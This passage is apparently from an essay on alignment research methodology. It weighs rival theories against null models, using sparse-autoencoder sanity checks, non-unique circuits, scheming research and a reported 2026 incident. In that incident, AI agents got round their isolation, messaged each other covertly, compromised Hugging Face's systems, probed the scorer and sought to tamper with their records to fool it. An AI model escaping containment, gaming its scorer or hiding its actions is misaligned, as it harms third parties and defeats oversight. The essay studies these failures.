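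These are good reasons not to divide the field evenly among all the theories anyone can think of, but weaker reasons for leaving almost nobody to work on the rivals. Moving ten people from an agenda with several hundred would hardly slow it down, and would double or triple the staff of any of the three dissenting agendas in the table.

### AI tools and the range of research

Researchers' growing use of AI may narrow the range of topics further. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued that AI could create scientific monocultures, as researchers come to favour the questions and methods that suit the tools. They warned that scientists might then believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those the tools could test. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure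 how often this happens.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues looked for the effect in about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5 per cent smaller range of topics, and led to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards areas where data are already plentiful. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the tools from the choices of the people who adopt them, and a 5 per cent contraction is fairly small.

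The result may not carry over to alignment research. The study concerns natural scientists, most of whom used AI to analyse data, whereas some alignment researchers now delegate parts of the research itself to AI. Shallow Review lists agendas that use existing models to align later ones and to explain what is happening inside other models. The mechanism could still apply, because tasks that a computer can score are easier to delegate. An AI system can label thousands of internal features or generate thousands of test questions, and someone can check a sample, but nobody has an equally quick way to check a new theory of what a goal is.

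Delegation could also make researchers' mistakes more alike. Two people who disagree about interpretability may give their experiments to the same model, which will have the same blind spots in both cases. One of these may be the tendency to favor confirming tests, which Jhaveri and colleagues found in language models.

AI systems could make alignment research more varied instead, since they reduce the work needed to develop a rival theory. A group of five that cannot spare anyone for a year of calculation might be able to give the work to a model. But the hundreds of people working on an established agenda can use the same models, and they usually have more money to run them.

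## Flaws in alignment research found with and without a rival account

A field where most people share the same assumptions can still find its own mistakes if direct tests are enough to reveal them. Researchers have recently found flaws in several assumptions about AI systems and the tools for studying them. They needed a rival account first in only some of these cases.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

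In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, taking a long series of actions on its own. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got round these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

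Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

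The claim that the agents were isolated is universal, like the exact second law, so one exception refutes it, even though only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were involved. The evidence was a record of messages between agents that should have been unable to send any. People could see from this record that the claim was false without a theory of what the agents were trying to do or how training had shaped them.

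The claim had been false for some time. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness it had found and approved a restart three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

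Someone who repairs each fault as it appears can keep believing that the repaired system is sound, much as a defender of the second law could always suppose one more outside cause. A colleague who expected the agents to keep looking for ways to reach each other would have had more reason to check again after the repair. A rival view might therefore have led to an earlier discovery, though warning signs always look clearer in hindsight.

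### Explaining what the agents did

The failure of isolation does not explain the agents' behaviour. In July Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer (the program that would mark their results) worked.

To compare possible motives, METR had AI systems label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, using one or more of seven motives. The AI systems found interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. They assigned each agent about 3.7 motives on average, so counting motives could not separate the two explanations. When they had to pick a primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 per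 cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

Another fact counts against the July explanation. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and many of the agents had already concluded that theirs was one of these. An agent that has concluded this has little reason to steal a solution.

These are low-level hypotheses of the kind Popper had in mind, and investigators could compare them by reading what the agents wrote. The reading was the weak point, because METR had no time to check the labels carefully and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful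 check, as physicists check one kind of thermometer against another.

Neither explanation covers why training produced agents that behaved this way, a question outside the agreed scope of the investigation. Impossible tasks may have pushed the agents towards cheating. Another possible cause, raised by one researcher, is that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, but that description fits either cause. An experiment might distinguish between them, but OpenAI has locked away the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents and told METR that even its own researchers cannot use it.

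### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Interpretability researchers have a different difficulty, since a method can give impressive results for the wrong reason. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Many researchers suppose that this list, x, is approximately a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction that stands for one concept, and nearly all of the amounts z are zero at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these directions and amounts from examples.

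Researchers evaluate the resulting features by having a language model describe what each one responds to, then testing how well the description predicts the feature's responses in new cases. They have often taken high scores as a sign that the autoencoder has found concepts the model being studied learned in training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to trained language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and to copies whose trained values they had replaced with random ones of the same average and spread. In many settings, features from the randomised models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the resulting features scored near chance.

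In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as they should if the model was building up abstract concepts. In the randomised models, they mostly still responded to only one word or a few. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, so it scores well. A random network can have such a feature because the same word always enters the network as the same numbers.

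Other results were more favourable to the scores. Earlier researchers had found that the scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and that autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that their smallest randomised models scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compares features from a trained model and its randomised version, and finds only small similarities. This is reassuring about the features but not about the scores, because two very different sets of features can score the same. The comparison also used the 70-million-parameter size, where the scores had already shown a gap.

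Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one baseline they froze every direction at its random starting point. In a milder one they let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from that point. The table gives some of their results, on scales where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Fully trained | Baseline | Directions in the baseline |
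|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 | Near random |
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.58 | Fixed at random |
| Describing features | 0.90 | 0.88 | Near random |
| Finding one feature that detects a given concept | 0.70 | 0.70 | Fixed at random |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | Near random |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | Fixed at random |

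Most of the close matches come from the milder baseline, and 37 degrees allows some learning. The detection test is the exception, partly because each autoencoder had 73,728 features. If that many random features were independent, the best match for a given concept would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four autoencoder designs tested found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth design found 43 per cent of the features, and nearly all the features in an easier version of the test. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

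A simpler check was to run the same procedure twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. Anyone who thought an autoencoder listed all the concepts a model uses could test this directly, without a rival theory or a random network.

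### Whether a null model is a rival

A random baseline is a null model, a deliberately uninteresting account of how a result could arise. It works like Feyerabend's rival theory T′ to the extent that it contradicts the accepted reading of the scores and changed what people could conclude from evidence they already had. A score of 0.90 for describing features looked like success until Korznikov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder could score 0.88 with its directions held near random ones.

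The effect on T is different, though. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that an autoencoder has found learned concepts. She expects a high score with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and guesses 0.1 if it is false. A high score raises the probability of the claim to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Then she learns from a random baseline that high scores are common without learned concepts, and changes the 0.1 to 0.8. The probability becomes

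(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

She is in almost the same position as when she started, because the null model only removed evidence that had seemed to support T. The kinetic theory did more, by turning a puzzling observation into evidence against T.

A null model is also much easier to produce than a rival theory, because anyone can randomise a network without a theory of how trained networks work. A null model is more useful than the second rule in Wason's puzzle, because it produces numbers, but it explains very little. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders look for, or that random networks may create or strengthen it, but they don't decide between these explanations.

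Null models can also include the assumption that most needs testing. The artificial data in the 2026 study were sums of a few directions, as the accepted picture requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a different picture from the 1990s, when researchers sorted a network's activity into distinct states and treated the network as a machine that moves from one state to another with each input. For example, a machine that checks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s needs only two states. Someone with this picture would ask which state the network is in rather than which concepts are active. Researchers would be unlikely to arrive at that question by using a random baseline.

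### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Other interpretability researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task. They test a proposed circuit by checking, for instance, whether it still gives the right answers without the rest of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests.

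They trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to do this, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

and

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Both formulas always give the right answer, but by different steps. If A and B are both 1, the two bracketed parts are each 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second.

Méloux and colleagues studied one network small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly. They could read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

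They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that matched their steps. A match was perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the formula. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

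Here a rival did have to come first, almost by definition, because nothing is wrong with a perfect circuit's score and the only way to show that the circuit isn't the unique explanation is to produce another. But nobody had to invent a theory, since a computer generated the rivals by going through every possibility. Stanford could count only the alternatives that scientists eventually thought of, while researchers studying a network this small can count ones that nobody had thought of, as long as they are built from the same logic gates.

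The extra circuits do not show that the first one is false either, since all of them pass equally well. The result is closer to Feyerabend's simpler argument, that a theory and its rival can agree on everything tested so far, than to the Brownian case.

Some researchers think uniqueness matters little if an explanation is useful. Méloux and colleagues describe an exchange in which Makelov and others warned that experiments on a network can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and others replied that explanations found this way still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

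That reply is good when researchers can check the predictions that matter. XOR has only four inputs, so they can test them all. A language model has far more inputs than anyone could test, and two explanations that agree on the tested ones may disagree on the rest. Safety researchers want to know what a model will do in situations they have not tried, so the choice of explanation can matter a great deal to them.

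Toy networks may exaggerate the problem, but related signs of it appear elsewhere. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), researchers can get substantially different circuits by replacing their examples of a concept with equivalent ones. The paper proposes guarantees that a circuit will remain stable under such changes. These would rule out circuits that depend on an accidental choice of examples, but a stable circuit could still be one of many.

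### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Some alignment researchers study whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. They say the earlier work attributed too many human traits to animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theoretical framework, and they urge researchers who study scheming to avoid these mistakes.

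A well-known example from the ape research is the psychologist Herbert Terrace's work with Nim, a chimpanzee he trained to use signs. Terrace at first thought Nim was combining signs into sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim's teachers had often signed first and that Nim had frequently copied them. Other researchers objected that Nim's unusual training explained the poor result. The modest hypothesis that Nim was responding to prompts was enough to make the recordings evidence against Terrace's earlier view, without a new theory of language.

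The comparison with apes also gives researchers a reason to look for prompting, imitation and missing controls, though a careful reader could notice these problems without knowing about Nim. The comparison supports Feyerabend's modest claim that another point of view suggests where to look. It is not a rival theory of how AI models behave, because it does not predict when a model will deceive.

The July incident provides newer evidence that is more than anecdotal. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. In the cases its staff saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Reasoning about how to evade human detection was rare and weak. This is evidence of covert behaviour during a test, but not of a long-term plan against the developers.

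The warning about human traits still applies. METR describes agents as altruistic towards their "peers", partly because the agents gave that motive in their written reasoning. That reasoning might be an accurate account of what drove their actions, or an imitation of how people explain themselves. The investigators also feared that their AI reviewers had been too charitable, which could bias the findings in the opposite direction.

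### Which of Feyerabend's conditions carry over

Feyerabend required a rival theory to gain independent support and to be a possible replacement for the theory it challenges. Perrin's measurements gave the kinetic theory that support. None of the alternatives in these cases has gained comparable support.

The accepted picture of features also lacks a quantity on which independent methods agree. It includes an equation, but researchers choose the number of features in advance, and the equation does not determine which features they should find. Two of Perrin's methods, based on different principles, gave values of Avogadro's number within a few per cent of each other. But the two autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features, even though they differed only in their starting values. Without such a quantity, it is hard to say what a rival would have to predict better.

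Alignment researchers have some quantitative laws. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a model is trained to score well with an imperfect judge, using a larger model to stand in for human judgement. As training continues, the model's true performance first improves and then gets worse, and they fitted formulas to this curve. The formulas resemble the law of displacement that a careful experimenter might have found without the kinetic theory. They describe a regularity but do not follow from a general theory of what goals a model acquires, so their success gives little support to any such theory.

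Feyerabend's second premise applies only partly to alignment research. Nobody could measure the heat that a Brownian grain took from the water, but researchers can read every number inside a neural network and rerun the network as often as they like. They do not agree, however, on what the numbers mean. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would be a closer parallel to the Brownian case, because more tests of the same kind might never reveal the difference. But researchers could still change the test or study the model's internal activity, so this barrier is probably not permanent.

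### The cost of rivals and of cheaper substitutes

Suppose ten researchers spend five years developing a rival theory, at $300,000 a year each, for a total of $15 million. Suppose also that the accepted theory has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a serious flaw that only a rival would reveal, and that this group has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the flaw in time if it exists. The project then has a 1 in 200 chance of success, and is worth its cost if an undetected flaw would do more than $3 billion of damage.

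All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the first probability even roughly. If the possible damage is large enough, the calculation will justify almost any rival, including hopeless ones. The calculation is more useful for comparing projects. Money should go first to groups whose theory contradicts a widely used assumption and could soon make a testable prediction.

Waiting for direct evidence is also more dangerous in alignment research than it was in thermodynamics. Physicists misunderstood Brownian motion for decades without harming anyone. The failure of OpenAI's isolation claim damaged another company's security, and a more capable system could do more harm before anyone recognised the flaw.

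Null models are the cheapest substitute for a rival theory. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent for that long. Researchers can use a null model to learn whether an impressive score means anything, but not what to believe instead.

Outside evaluators cost more. The Hugging Face investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had no product to protect, and they corrected a common account of the agents' motives. But OpenAI supplied the credits, limited the questions and could remove confidential details. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Outside evaluators can also share the developer's assumptions.

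In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design an experiment together and say in advance which results would count against each side. This could help identify the cause of the July incident. If impossible tasks led the agents to cheat, the cheating should mostly disappear when every task has a solution. If training had taught them to cooperate whatever the task, they should keep contacting each other about as often. Two groups could agree on these predictions and run the test on a similar model. The result would count against at least one group's explanation, but it might not reveal a cause that neither group had thought of.
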